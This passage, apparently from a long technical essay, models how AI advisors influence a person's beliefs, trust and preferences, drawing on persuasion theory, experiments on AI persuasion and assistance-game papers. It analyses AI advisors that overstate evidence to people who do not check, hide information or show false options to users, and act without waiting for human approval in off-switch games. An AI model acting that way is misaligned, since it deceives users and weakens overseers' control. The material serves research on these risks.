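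Dana gains nothing from this advice. She takes a sound job with probability 0.4 and a shaky one with probability 0.4, so the expected gain from sound jobs cancels the expected loss from shaky ones.

| How the advisor speaks | Probability that Dana goes | Expected value to Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk, and she knows about the fee | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 0.4 | 4 |
| Best persuasive rule, which she knows | 0.8 | 0 |
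| Always "sound", and she believes it | 1 | −2 |

Neither theory covers the last row, because both assume that nobody is fooled. In that row, Dana either doesn't know about the fee or doesn't allow for it.

The persuasive rule also depends on the advisor knowing Dana's type. Suppose it gives each type probability 0.5. With q at 2/3, only a career-minded Dana follows the recommendation, so the advisor earns 0.4 on average. If it lowers q to 1/9, her belief after "Go" rises to 0.857, both types go, and the advisor earns about 0.47. The advisor therefore prefers the lower q, which misleads her much less often and raises the expected value to a career-minded Dana from 0 to about 3.3. If she told this advisor that she puts her career first, it would return to the higher q and her expected value would fall back to 0, whereas an advisor that serves her could use information about her preferences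 to help her.

When the two sides meet repeatedly, the advisor can also offer better information later in exchange for compliance now. Suppose Dana will have offers from two unrelated firms, and the advisor earns a fee of 2 if she takes the first job and 1 if she takes the second. Using the best one-off rule each time earns it 0.8 × 2 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.4. It could instead recommend the first job whatever it learns, and announce that it will be fairly honest about the second only if she takes the first. The first job is worth −2 to her. If the advisor recommends the second job only a third of the time when that firm is shaky, its advice about that firm is worth 2 to her, just enough to offset the loss. She then takes the first job for certain and the second with probability 0.6, so the advisor earns 2.6.

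Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making*, study the general case, where the person's actions also change the state. An algorithm can find the advisor's best rule in polynomial time if the person considers only the present reward, but even approximating that rule is NP-hard if the person plans ahead. In the second case, the advisor can still efficiently compute a strategy that relies on threats to withhold future information.

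### When the person also asks another AI

Dana may take the advisor's answer to a second system. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an advisor that can predict what a person's own AI assistant would recommend but doesn't know whether the person will ask it. The person estimates a number by averaging the available figures, weighted by how much they trust each source. The advisor wants the final estimate to be as close as possible to a target g, which may be the true value or one that suits the advisor.

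Let b₀ be the person's own first guess and mₚ the assistant's figure. The weights u and v show how much the person trusts the advisor and the assistant, relative to that first guess. If the person consults the assistant with probability p, the advisor's best message is

m = g + (g − b₀)/u + Δ(g − mₚ)

with

Δ = (1 + 1/u) · pt / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p], where t = v/(1 + u)

The second term corrects for the person's first guess, and the third offsets the assistant's influence. Suppose Dana thinks the firm can pay its staff for another 12 months, and the advisor correctly believes it can pay them for 18. Her assistant would also tell her 12, and she gives her own guess and each source equal weight. If she had no assistant, the advisor would report 24, which she would average with her 12 to reach 18. If she always consulted the assistant, the advisor would report 30. The advisor misses its target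 only when it is uncertain whether she will ask the assistant. With p = 0.5, it reports about 25.8, which leaves her at 18.9 if she doesn't ask and at 16.6 if she does.

The push against the assistant grows with p, but it rises and then falls as her relative trust t in the assistant increases. The advisor has little to correct when she hardly listens to the assistant, and corrections have almost no effect once she listens to little else.

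This advisor's objective is for her to believe the truth, yet it reports a figure well above it. The result assumes that she treats each figure as a sincere but noisy estimate. Liu and Sinchaisri note that their decision maker does not decode the advisor's strategy, whereas cheap-talk models assume that the decision maker does. Their experiment gives the averaging rule some support. In a forecasting game with 69 participants, people who saw recommendations from two AI sources kept roughly a third of the weight on their own first forecast. A simple policy of offsetting the second source's error reduced the average error of the final forecasts but did not remove it, partly because the policy ignored the weight people kept on their own forecast.

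### Trust as a weight

The same averaging rule gives the trust variable w a precise meaning. If Dana hears the figure m, her belief moves a fraction w of the way towards it:

b′ = b + w(m − b)

Return to the original example, in which the advisor has her interests at heart but doesn't know her type. The earlier calculation of what exaggeration could achieve used w = 0.2, where an honest 0.8 leaves her at 0.48 and is worth 0, while an overstated 1.0 takes her to 0.52 and is worth 3. Overstatement helps only over a narrow range of trust:

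| Trust w | Value of reporting 0.8 | Value of reporting 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.167 to 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.25 to 0.762 | 3 | 3 |
| Above 0.762 | 3 | 2.6 |

In the last row, a home-minded Dana is so trusting that the overstatement persuades her too. An advisor that overstates has to know w quite accurately, or it risks its reputation without gaining anything.

To see what reputation changes, let Dana return with a similar offer from a new firm many times, always with a belief of 0.4. After each decision she checks, with probability d, whether the stated figure matched the advisor's evidence. If she catches an overstatement, w drops to 0.1 and stays there, so that no message can take her past 0.5 again. If she finds an honest report, w rises to 0.3, and honest reports work from then on. If she doesn't check, w stays at 0.2. With discount factor γ, a policy of overstating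 until caught is worth

3 / [1 − γ(1 − d)]

to her in total, whereas honesty from the start is worth

3γd / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − d))]

Honesty is better than overstating when d, the probability that she checks, exceeds (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.11 at γ = 0.9. If she checks a quarter of the time, honesty is worth 20.8 and overstating 9.2. If she checks one time in twenty, honesty is worth 9.3 and overstating 20.7. Honesty has no advantage in a single consultation. A planner that maximises her reward will therefore be honest with people who check and return, and will overstate to those who don't, unless its designer rules that out.

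Checking the advisor's evidence takes effort, and watching outcomes is a poor substitute. A single shaky firm would disprove a claim of certainty, but at w = 0.2 any figure above 0.9 persuades a career-minded Dana, so the advisor could always claim 0.91. If the true probability is 0.8, each outcome shifts the log odds towards 0.8 and away from 0.91 by only about 0.057 on average. Dana would need around 53 outcomes before the odds against the advisor's figure reached 20 to 1. She is unlikely to take that many jobs, but an auditor could pool the outcomes of many users.

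### Learning whether an advisor is reliable

A more careful Dana would work out how much to trust the advisor instead of following a fixed rule. In the fee example, suppose she gives probability 0.5 to an honest advisor, who calls a firm sound only when it is, and 0.5 to a paid one, who calls every firm sound. After hearing "sound", she puts the probability that the firm is sound at 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, and goes. The message also lowers her probability that the advisor is honest from 0.5 to about 0.29, because a paid advisor always sends it. If the firm turns out to be shaky, that probability falls to zero. If the firm turns out to be sound, it only returns to 0.5, because both kinds of advisor call a sound firm sound. Only a warning can raise her trust above 0.5, because a paid advisor would never give one.

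Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, build this kind of updating into a POMDP. A software agent receives suggested actions from a source of unknown reliability. The source picks them by the exponential rule that De Peuter and Kaski used for a person's first idea, with λ in place of β₁ as the measure of reliability. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3, a source with λ = 1 suggests them with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The agent keeps a probability for each of five values of λ along with its belief about the world, and it updates both after every suggestion.

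In a simulated task where a rover samples rocks, an agent that ignored all suggestions earned a reward of 21.6 per trial. When the source was poor (λ = 1), an agent that followed every suggestion earned 12.4, and one that wrongly assumed λ = 5 earned 15.0, so trusting a poor source too much was much worse than ignoring it. An agent that learned λ earned 23.6, the same as one that knew it from the start. Allowing for possible drift in the source's quality reduced this only to 23.3. Asmar and Kochenderfer also let the agent request a suggestion, which either reduces its reward or uses up part of a limited supply. The agent then faces roughly the same decision as Dana when she considers whether to consult anyone.

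University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes experiments in which 89 participants received advice from seven artificial advisers that differed in skill, confidence and how closely their confidence matched their accuracy. The participants took too little account of these differences and consistently gave too much weight to their own judgement. They improved with advice, but less than they could have.

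### Correct advice that nobody needed

Trust can also fall when the advisor makes no mistakes. In Steyvers and Mayer's model, each unnecessary message makes the person less likely to follow the next one. The advisor sees how familiar the situation is and whether the person decided correctly, and must infer the person's engagement from these. One 100-step simulation alternated between 20 familiar situations and 20 unfamiliar ones. People were right 91% of the time when the advisor planned when to speak, 85% when it always spoke and 77% when it never did.

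Silence is less useful when people need more help. When the simulated person was right only 70% or 80% of the time in familiar situations, the best policy was to speak every time. Silence also has less of an advantage when engagement changes faster. When engagement adjusted by 10% per step, planned silence beat constant advice by 87.0% to 80.9%. When it adjusted by 50%, people regained their engagement quickly, and the gap narrowed to 86.4% against 84.9%.

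In the model, the person's engagement, or readiness to follow advice, rises after a mistake, even one made without advice. In an unfamiliar situation, engagement rises with probability 0.7 whether or not the advisor speaks, but it can fall only if the advisor speaks. In a familiar situation, speaking always lowers it. An advisor rewarded for engagement instead of correct decisions would therefore never give advice.

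### How far people move

Psychologists measure something very close to w. The weight of advice is how far a person moves after hearing advice, divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Musso and Kappes (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, measured it in two experiments with 138 and 578 participants. In each of the 32 or 26 rounds, participants chose an investment, received advice from an AI system or a human, and could then change their choice. Their incentives were tied to the results. The average weight was 0.43. If Dana gave the advisor that weight, an honest report of 0.8 would move her from 0.4 to 0.57, and the advisor would have no reason to exaggerate. The 0.43 average is close to the result of the South Korean study by Choi and colleagues, in which 37% of the difference between two pension recommendations carried over to people's portfolios.

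Musso and Kappes found that people slightly preferred human advisors, but found no difference in how much people used advice from the two sources. Researchers at City St George's, University of London, reported the same pattern in 2026. According to Ракурс's *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, more than 1,250 participants first stated which kind of advisor they wanted. They then made an investment, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI advisor, and could adjust their choice, which carried real gains and losses. Most disliked AI and preferred a human, but AI advice changed their investments as much as human advice did.

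Landes, Francis and Everett's *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* found a similar result for moral questions. Participants rated human advisors as more trustworthy than language models, but the two persuaded them equally well in everyday dilemmas. Reported trust is therefore a poor measure of w, and an advisor that asks Dana whether she trusts it may learn little about how she will respond. But in Musso and Kappes's experiments, people who strongly preferred one kind of advisor did give that kind more weight.

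A sharper test of the theory is whether people make allowances for an advisor's interests. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and a chatbot that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The effect was just as large when the researchers presented the chatbot as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. Humans paid to persuade participants also influenced their choices, but significantly less.

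No sensible preference could favour the worse fund, so choosing it can be treated as a mistake rather than an unusual preference. The participants' choices count against the cheap-talk model as a description of people. Under that model, Dana would ignore an advisor with a known fee, but the participants behaved more like the Dana in the last row of the first table. However, they were only choosing between two imaginary funds, and might be warier of a real salesperson or after a real loss.

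### When advice changes nothing

The donation experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* seems to suggest the opposite. Participants gave an average of £25.8 out of a possible £97 after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, £28.3 after talking to another participant and £30.4 with no advice. None of the differences was significant. The data favour no difference between AI advice and no advice by about 2.4 to 1, which is rather weak evidence, so a small drop in giving remains possible.

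Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, which makes the result more puzzling. The transcripts suggest an explanation. The AI affirmed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, and never openly challenged anyone. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly to make the donation decision, it gave away the whole £97 all 20 times. But in conversation it suggested an average of £36.7, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.9.

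Under the averaging rule, a person's view moves by w times the distance between the message and their present view. An advisor that adapts its message to the person shrinks that distance, so the person hardly moves even if w is high. This is how a trusted advisor can have no measurable influence. If the AI had kept to £97 and received a weight of 0.43, someone planning to give £30 would have ended up near £59. That figure is only an illustration, because demanding everything might have lowered the weight.

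Instructions to persuade produce a different outcome. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to raise donations by explaining what a gift would achieve. People gave 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus when Claude tried to persuade them than when professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did. People give up £1 they already have more easily than a possible £97, so the instructions may not account for the whole difference between the two experiments. Still, the experiments suggest that the advisor's objective matters at least as much as the person's trust. A human model fitted to conversations with an agreeable advisor would be of little use for predicting how the same people respond to one that is trying to change their minds.

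### Predicting a change of belief

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, collected data that a designer could use to fit such a model. Their 1,035 participants each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100. They then talked to GPT-4o for 5 to 10 turns and rated the belief again. In some conditions the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful, such as encouraging unnecessary spending, or benign, such as pointing out cheaper options. In some conditions it also knew the participant's background and personality.

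Beliefs rose by an average of 3.3 points, but the standard deviation was about 22 and the median change was near zero. Most people's beliefs barely changed, while a minority's changed a lot, in either direction. The average understates the chatbot's influence if the harmful and benign aims pushed people in opposite directions, as their descriptions suggest.

Shen and colleagues then asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the transcript and the initial rating. Predicted and actual changes correlated at about 0.4 to 0.5. GPT-4o did best, with a typical error of about 20 points, compared with about 22 for predicting no change for everyone. According to the paper's abstract, the models systematically underestimate how far people move, but the detailed results are more mixed. GPT-4o predicted too little movement, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 predicted too much,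 and DeepSeek-V3.1 was almost exactly right on average when it had no personal information. Adding participants' demographics and personality scores hardly helped.

Tools for detecting manipulation did even worse. Ratings of a conversation's overall persuasiveness correlated only weakly (0.14) with how much beliefs changed, and the other detectors showed no reliable relationship. The wording of a message is therefore not enough to establish its effect. An advisor that tracks b has to keep checking with the person, for example by asking what Dana now thinks of the firm, instead of assuming its last message worked as planned.

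### Influence without a recommendation

People in all these studies knew they were receiving advice, but writing assistants influence people less obviously. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

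*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, extended this to more political topics in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. The assistant offered biased autocomplete suggestions as people wrote, and their attitudes in a later survey moved towards its position. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, the suggestions leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and votes for convicted criminals. They had more effect than similar points in static text. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly 0.5 points on a 1-to-5 scale and reports that it occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text.

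The researchers also warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards, but neither step reduced the effect. This is hard to reconcile with a human model in which all influence passes through w, because a warning ought to lower w. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests a possible mechanism. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already filtered the ideas they saw. A warning may make people judge each idea more strictly without helping them think of the ideas the assistant left out. That study was not designed to prove cause and effect, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

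For Dana, the equivalent would be an advisor that helps her list pros and cons but keeps suggesting pros. The advisor never states a probability, so the averaging rule has no value for m. De Peuter and Kaski's two-step rule comes closer to covering this case, because its first step describes which options come to mind. A modeller could extend that step to reasons by adding a variable for how readily each reason occurs to Dana and letting the advisor's suggestions change that variable.

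Some effects also build up over many exchanges. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants completed 300 trials in which they judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answer on about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them, and their own judgements became more biased. A model that resets the person's way of judging evidence after each consultation would not capture this growing bias.

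### What to put in the human model

These results make about 0.4 a reasonable starting value for w when the advice is a number and the decision is financial. They give much less reason to use one value for everybody. Suppose half of all people ignore the advisor and the other half give it a weight of 0.86, for an average of 0.43. An advisor that assumes 0.43 for everyone expects an honest report of 0.8 to be worth 3. But the first half keep their belief of 0.4 and gain nothing, while the second half move to 0.74 and gain 3 on average, so the advice is worth an average of 1.5 across everyone.

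If the advisor notices the shortfall and concludes that people are too cautious, it may start to overstate. Reporting 1.0 doesn't change the beliefs of people who ignore the report, but it moves everyone else's belief to 0.92. At that belief, a home-minded Dana takes a job worth −0.8 to her, and the average falls to 1.3.

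## Why an advisor that shares the person's goal may still withhold information

An advisor that earns a fee from the firm has a reason to keep facts from Dana. An assistance game removes this reason by giving the advisor Dana's reward function. The well-meaning advisor of the last section still overstated its evidence, but only because Dana gave honest reports too little weight. If the two share a goal and she reasons perfectly, telling her more seems harmless, though whether it is depends on what counts as withholding information.

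### One goal, two points of view

*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) introduced the hidden-goal MDP, in which the assistant sees the world and the person's actions but not the person's goal. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes assistants of this kind built for two computer games and for finding folders on a desktop computer. They substantially reduced the user's effort. In this model the person follows a fixed rule, which need not be a good one.

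*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person as a player too, and proves that the best behaviour for someone working alone may not be best when a machine is learning from it. Laidlaw and colleagues write that assistance games remove incentives for deception because the assistant's reward depends on the person's real goal, not her feedback.

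In this early work, only the goal was hidden. A 2020 definition by Shah and colleagues also allowed the players to see different parts of the world, but *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to study the consequences. Its partially observable assistance game is a two-player Dec-POMDP in which the shared reward depends on θ, which only the person sees. Dana's consultation is such a game if the advisor's reward equals hers.

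### The value of information

For a person deciding alone, a standard theorem says that more information never hurts. Let o be a signal that she may see before choosing an action a. Then

Σₒ Pr(o) maxₐ E[R | o, a] ≥ maxₐ E[R | a]

On the left she chooses after seeing the signal, and on the right she chooses without it. She can't do worse on the left, because she can always ignore the signal. For a career-minded Dana, for example, full disclosure raises the expected value from 0 to 4.

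The theorem assumes the signal comes from a source that makes no choices. It can fail between rivals, and Emmons and colleagues cite work from 1990 in which every player is worse off once a fact becomes common knowledge. Later papers proved that extra information can't hurt players who share a reward, but only in games where everyone acts once and at the same time. Those results don't cover an assistant whose actions change what the person sees.

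Emmons and colleagues call signal A less informative than signal B if someone who doesn't know the state could produce A by adding noise to B, but couldn't produce B from A in the same way. An action by the assistant is observation interference if another action would have had the same effects on the world and on the immediate reward but given the person a more informative signal. They avoid the word "deception" because, although interference makes the person less certain, she can still work out correct probabilities for the state if she knows the assistant's policy.

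### An assistant that knows something the person doesn't

In the first example, an assistant installs software on a remote computer where error logging is off. The installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only after a successful installation and expects 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its own failures. Earlier work had shown that training on human ratings can instead reward an assistant for hiding error messages.

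The general theorem applies when the assistant has no private information, meaning the person's observations determine everything the assistant has seen. In that case, at least one optimal pair of policies includes no interfering actions. The proof extends the idea that a person can ignore a signal. It replaces each interfering action with the more informative one, and the person adds the missing noise herself, so she behaves as before and the reward doesn't change.

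The proof fails when the assistant knows something the person doesn't. Suppose a person wants to install one of ten versions of a program and sees a list of the available versions. The assistant sees which versions are compatible with her other software, but it can only remove versions from the list. Its best policy is to remove every incompatible version, so that any version she picks will work. If all combinations of availability and compatibility with at least one suitable version are equally likely, she would succeed only about 53% of the time with the full list. Every optimal pair of policies in this game uses interfering actions, even though the person plays optimally.

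This example is consistent with the value-of-information theorem, because the filtered list contains less information only for someone who doesn't know how the assistant filters it. A person who knows the rule no longer sees the available versions that wouldn't have worked, but she can tell that every version listed is compatible, which the full list doesn't show.

Emmons and colleagues therefore add a second definition, which compares policies instead of single actions. A policy interferes if, at some step, the assistant could have chosen its action by another rule that had the same effects on the world and the reward but was more informative to a person who knew the rule. They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies without this kind of interference. To do so, they pick, at each step, the optimal policy that leaves the person least uncertain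 about the state. If a more informative policy existed, the person could add noise to its signals and earn the same reward, so that policy would also be optimal. It would also leave her less uncertain, which contradicts the choice.

This result extends the value-of-information theorem to a team, where the comparison has to be between policies because the assistant's choice of what to show is itself evidence. The second definition also covers behavior that people might not consider interference. For example, an assistant that knows a door is locked and doesn't try the handle may be interfering, because the person would have learned that the door is locked by watching it try.

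Interfering actions are also unnecessary if the assistant can send free messages that convey everything it has observed. It can then leave the list of versions unchanged and tell the person which are compatible. Dana's advisor can send such messages because all its evidence fits into one number. If she believes an honest report of 0.8, no policy does better than reporting honestly.

### False displays as questions

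A person acting optimally may have to use her choices to communicate with the assistant, but people often pick whatever looks best at the time. Emmons and colleagues describe someone choosing between two computers for a job. Computers use either graphics processors or ordinary processors, and the ordinary ones come in two brands. She cares a lot about the type of computer and a little about the brand, and the assistant doesn't know either preference. Her choice now is worth 1 if she gets what she favours. Later the assistant must choose a type for her, which is worth 10 if it picks the one she favours and 0 otherwise.

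Suppose both computers on offer now have ordinary processors, and her possible preferences are equally likely. If she sees the true descriptions, she picks her favourite brand and gets 1. Her choice reveals nothing about the type she favours, so the assistant has to guess later, and the average total is 6. If the assistant instead makes one of the computers look like a graphics machine, her choice shows which type she favours. She gets her favourite brand only half the time, but the later choice is worth 10, so the average total is 10.5.

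She could achieve the same total without interference by using her choice as a code, for example by picking the first computer if she favours graphics processors. But she and the assistant would have to agree on the code beforehand, and she would have to ignore her taste in brands to send the message. Emmons and colleagues prove that, in every optimal pair of policies for this game, either the assistant interferes under both definitions or the person doesn't simply pick what is best for her now. Letting only the assistant send messages changes nothing, because she has the missing information. If both can send messages, she states which type she favours and picks her favourite brand, and the total is 11. They also prove in general that free communication in both directions removes the incentive to interfere.

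The equivalent for Dana would be an advisor that invents a second job offer to see which one she prefers. This is hard to distinguish from deception, because she would be choosing as if the offer were real. In response to the suggestion that the assistant should just ask, Emmons and colleagues point out that repeated questions are cumbersome when the assistant has many decisions to make. But a single question about her priorities could inform many later decisions, so the case for showing people false information is weak wherever they can talk to the assistant.

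### A person who chooses noisily

The third incentive arises even if neither side has private information. The person follows the Boltzmann rule, which reduces to the logistic rule when there are two options. She has to choose between two settings for a computer command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her the full manual, which tells her which setting is better and by how much, or a summary, which tells her only which is better. With β = 1, the expected rewards are

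- manual: ½ × 7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ × 1 × e/(e + 1), or about 3.86
- summary: 4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or about 3.93

The summary does better because she becomes careless when she knows that little is at stake. She picks the worse setting 27% of the time if she knows the difference is 1, but less than 2% of the time if she knows only that it averages 4. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every β above zero there is a game in which every optimal assistant interferes under both definitions. Communication doesn't remove the incentive to interfere, because neither side has anything to tell the other. The incentive would disappear if she always chose the better option.

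The gain is small, and in this example the manual is better if she is less reliable, with β below about 0.77. The result comes entirely from the assumption that people make more mistakes when they know the stakes are low. Emmons and colleagues explain it partly by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include the manual's length.

The incentive to withhold a detail also requires that the detail would not change which option is best. Suppose that, given the advisor's evidence, the probability that Dana's firm is sound is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1. A vague report would leave her estimate at 0.8. With β = 0.5, a career-minded Dana does slightly better with the vague report (5.72 against 5.70), because going is right for her in both cases. A home-minded Dana should go only if the probability is 1, and the vague report reduces her expected value from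 0.48 to −0.32. An advisor that doesn't know her type therefore expects 3.1 from the exact report and 2.7 from the vague one.

### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice between five products. Each product has two scores, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The person sees every product's first score, and the assistant sees the second score of some products. The assistant can't speak, but it can hide products before the person chooses using the noisy rule. Hiding products with low second scores passes on what the assistant knows, but it may also hide a product with an excellent first score.

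When the assistant knew two of the second scores and the person chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for her. As her choices became more reliable, hiding that many did more harm than good. If the assistant had no private information, each product it hid lowered the reward. The best number of products to hide rose with the number of second scores the assistant knew, up to a limit.

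The extreme cases have exact answers. The table gives the average value of the chosen product:

| Products hidden | Assistant knows all second scores, person picks the best first score | Assistant knows all second scores, person picks at random | Assistant knows no second scores, person picks the best first score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 1.08 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
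| 3 | 1.42 | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

If the assistant could tell her the second scores, and she added them up correctly, the average would be about 1.48, which is better than the assistant can achieve by hiding products.

### When to leave the decision to the person

A related question is when an assistant with private information should let the person decide. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an assistant can act, wait for the person's approval or switch itself off. If the person is rational and knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant never loses anything by waiting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where each side knows something the other doesn't.

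In their main example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The person knows whether her operating system is old or new, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she approves only on the new system, and the average reward is 1. Under the best pair of policies, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. She can then infer from a request for approval that the code is modern, so she approves on the new system and refuses on the old one. The average reward is then (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4, or 1.75. The assistant acts without her approval partly so that she can learn from its requests which kind of code it has.

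If the assistant could tell her the type of code, she would refuse both mismatches and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always leave the decision to the person without loss if it can communicate everything it has observed, or if its observations add nothing to hers. If the person can communicate everything she has observed, the assistant never needs to wait for her. Both results hold for Dana. Her expected value is 3 whether the advisor reports its 0.8 and she believes it, or she reveals her type and the advisor decides.

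More information for either side never lowers the best reward the two can achieve, but it can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the person sees only the first digit of the version number, and the assistant always waits. If she sees the whole number, the best average reward rises from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant waits for only one of the two types of code. Allowing the assistant one extra message can even change its policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. A designer who values the person's control for its own sake therefore can't count on small improvements in communication to protect that control.

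### What each side must know about the other

These optimal policies often require the person to know how the assistant behaves. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows what can happen when the person doesn't treat the assistant's questions as evidence. A warehouse robot plans to take an item from a high shelf, and only the robot can sense whether the shelf is damaged. The operator thinks the probability of damage is 0.3. She values the attempt at 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged, for an average of 49, so she would approve it if asked. Asking reduces the payoff by 100, so a robot that expects her approval doesn't ask, even when it knows the shelf is damaged. If she understood that the robot asks only when the shelf is damaged, she would stop it when it asked. Tong finds that people can learn this over repeated rounds,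 from the outcomes and the robot's questions, but the analysis of this learning is only partial.

Garber and colleagues also consider a person who ignores what the assistant's waiting reveals. Giving such a person more information can lower the shared reward, so an assistant that shares her goal may withhold information from her.

An assistant can also infer too little from what the person does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. The next block must go beside the stack for the first shape, but can go beside it or on top for the second. Suppose the person wants the first shape, to which the robot gives a probability of only 0.3, and she puts a block beside the stack. If the robot assumes that she is simply building, it expects someone who wants the second shape to do the same half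 the time, so its estimate rises only to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.46. It therefore builds the second shape, as it would have done wherever she had put the block.

A robot that expects a person to choose informative actions would conclude that she wants the first shape, because someone who wanted the second would have put the block on top. Other researchers have worried that such a robot is more sensitive to wrong assumptions about the person. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the robot is easier to correct even when those assumptions are wrong, because it responds more to her actions.

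Even when both sides understand the game, several pairs of policies may be optimal. The theorems about interference prove that an open policy is among the best, but not that training will find it. An advisor that told Dana only "go if your career matters most" would also achieve 3, without revealing the odds. Training on the shared reward alone does not favour the honest report of 0.8 over this advice. A designer could break such ties in favour of disclosure without losing any reward, and the proof for policies uses essentially the same tie-break.

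Garber and colleagues ask how often situations like their examples arise in the real world. Neither they nor Emmons and colleagues tested their results on people. Many of the examples depend on an assistant that can act or hide things but can't speak. Since a chat advisor can speak, the main limits are the person's time and understanding. Emmons and colleagues expect these limits to matter in practice, and note that AI assistants already search the web and return only summaries.

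The definition of interference doesn't fit this case well, because an action counts as interference only if the more informative alternative has the same immediate reward. If reading the evidence reduces Dana's payoff by 0.5, sending it has a lower immediate reward than leaving it out, so an advisor that leaves it out is not interfering. The theory therefore doesn't cover saving the reader's time, which is probably the most common reason for leaving things out.

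A person who sees only a summary also can't tell why the advisor left something out. An advisor with a fee to earn could omit the facts that would have kept Dana in her present job, and its summary might look the same as an honest one. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere with what users observe and let users override the interference. Disclosure would also bring practice closer to the theory, which measures a policy by what it reveals to someone who knows the policy.

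## When advice changes what the person wants

So far, advice has changed Dana's beliefs, her trust and her choice, but not her preferences θ. Now suppose she arrives home-minded. The advisor reports that the firm is sound with probability 0.8, and she believes the report. The advisor then spends the rest of the conversation on ambition: where she had hoped to be by now, who has overtaken her, and how she will feel in ten years if she stays. By the end she is career-minded, and she goes. Going is worth −0.8 under the preferences she arrived with and 6 under her new ones. If the advisor had stopped after its report, she would have stayed, which is worth 0 to either type.

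No fact about the world settles whether the advisor lowered Dana's expected reward by 0.8 or raised it by 6, because both figures use the same probability that the firm is sound. Gori and colleagues define the best assistance as whatever maximises the person's expected total reward, but Dana now has two reward functions, and they give different answers about whether the advice helped her.

### Preferences as part of the state

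Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model such cases as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It is a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, {R_θ}⟩. To an MDP's states S and actions A it adds a set Θ of internal states the person may be in, which changes the other two parts:

- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a changes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
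- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step as judged by someone in internal state θ.

We can use any θ to evaluate any step, including steps at which the person is in a different state. So a home-minded Dana can have a view on what the advisor should do if she becomes career-minded.

Predicting how advice changes what the person wants adds no difficulty in principle. A modeller can let the human model H return a new θ′ along with the new belief and trust, and the advisor still faces a single-agent problem. But the model still lacks a reward. Carroll and colleagues prove that a DR-MDP becomes an ordinary MDP once the designer has chosen a utility function over whole histories, but their proof doesn't help the designer choose one.

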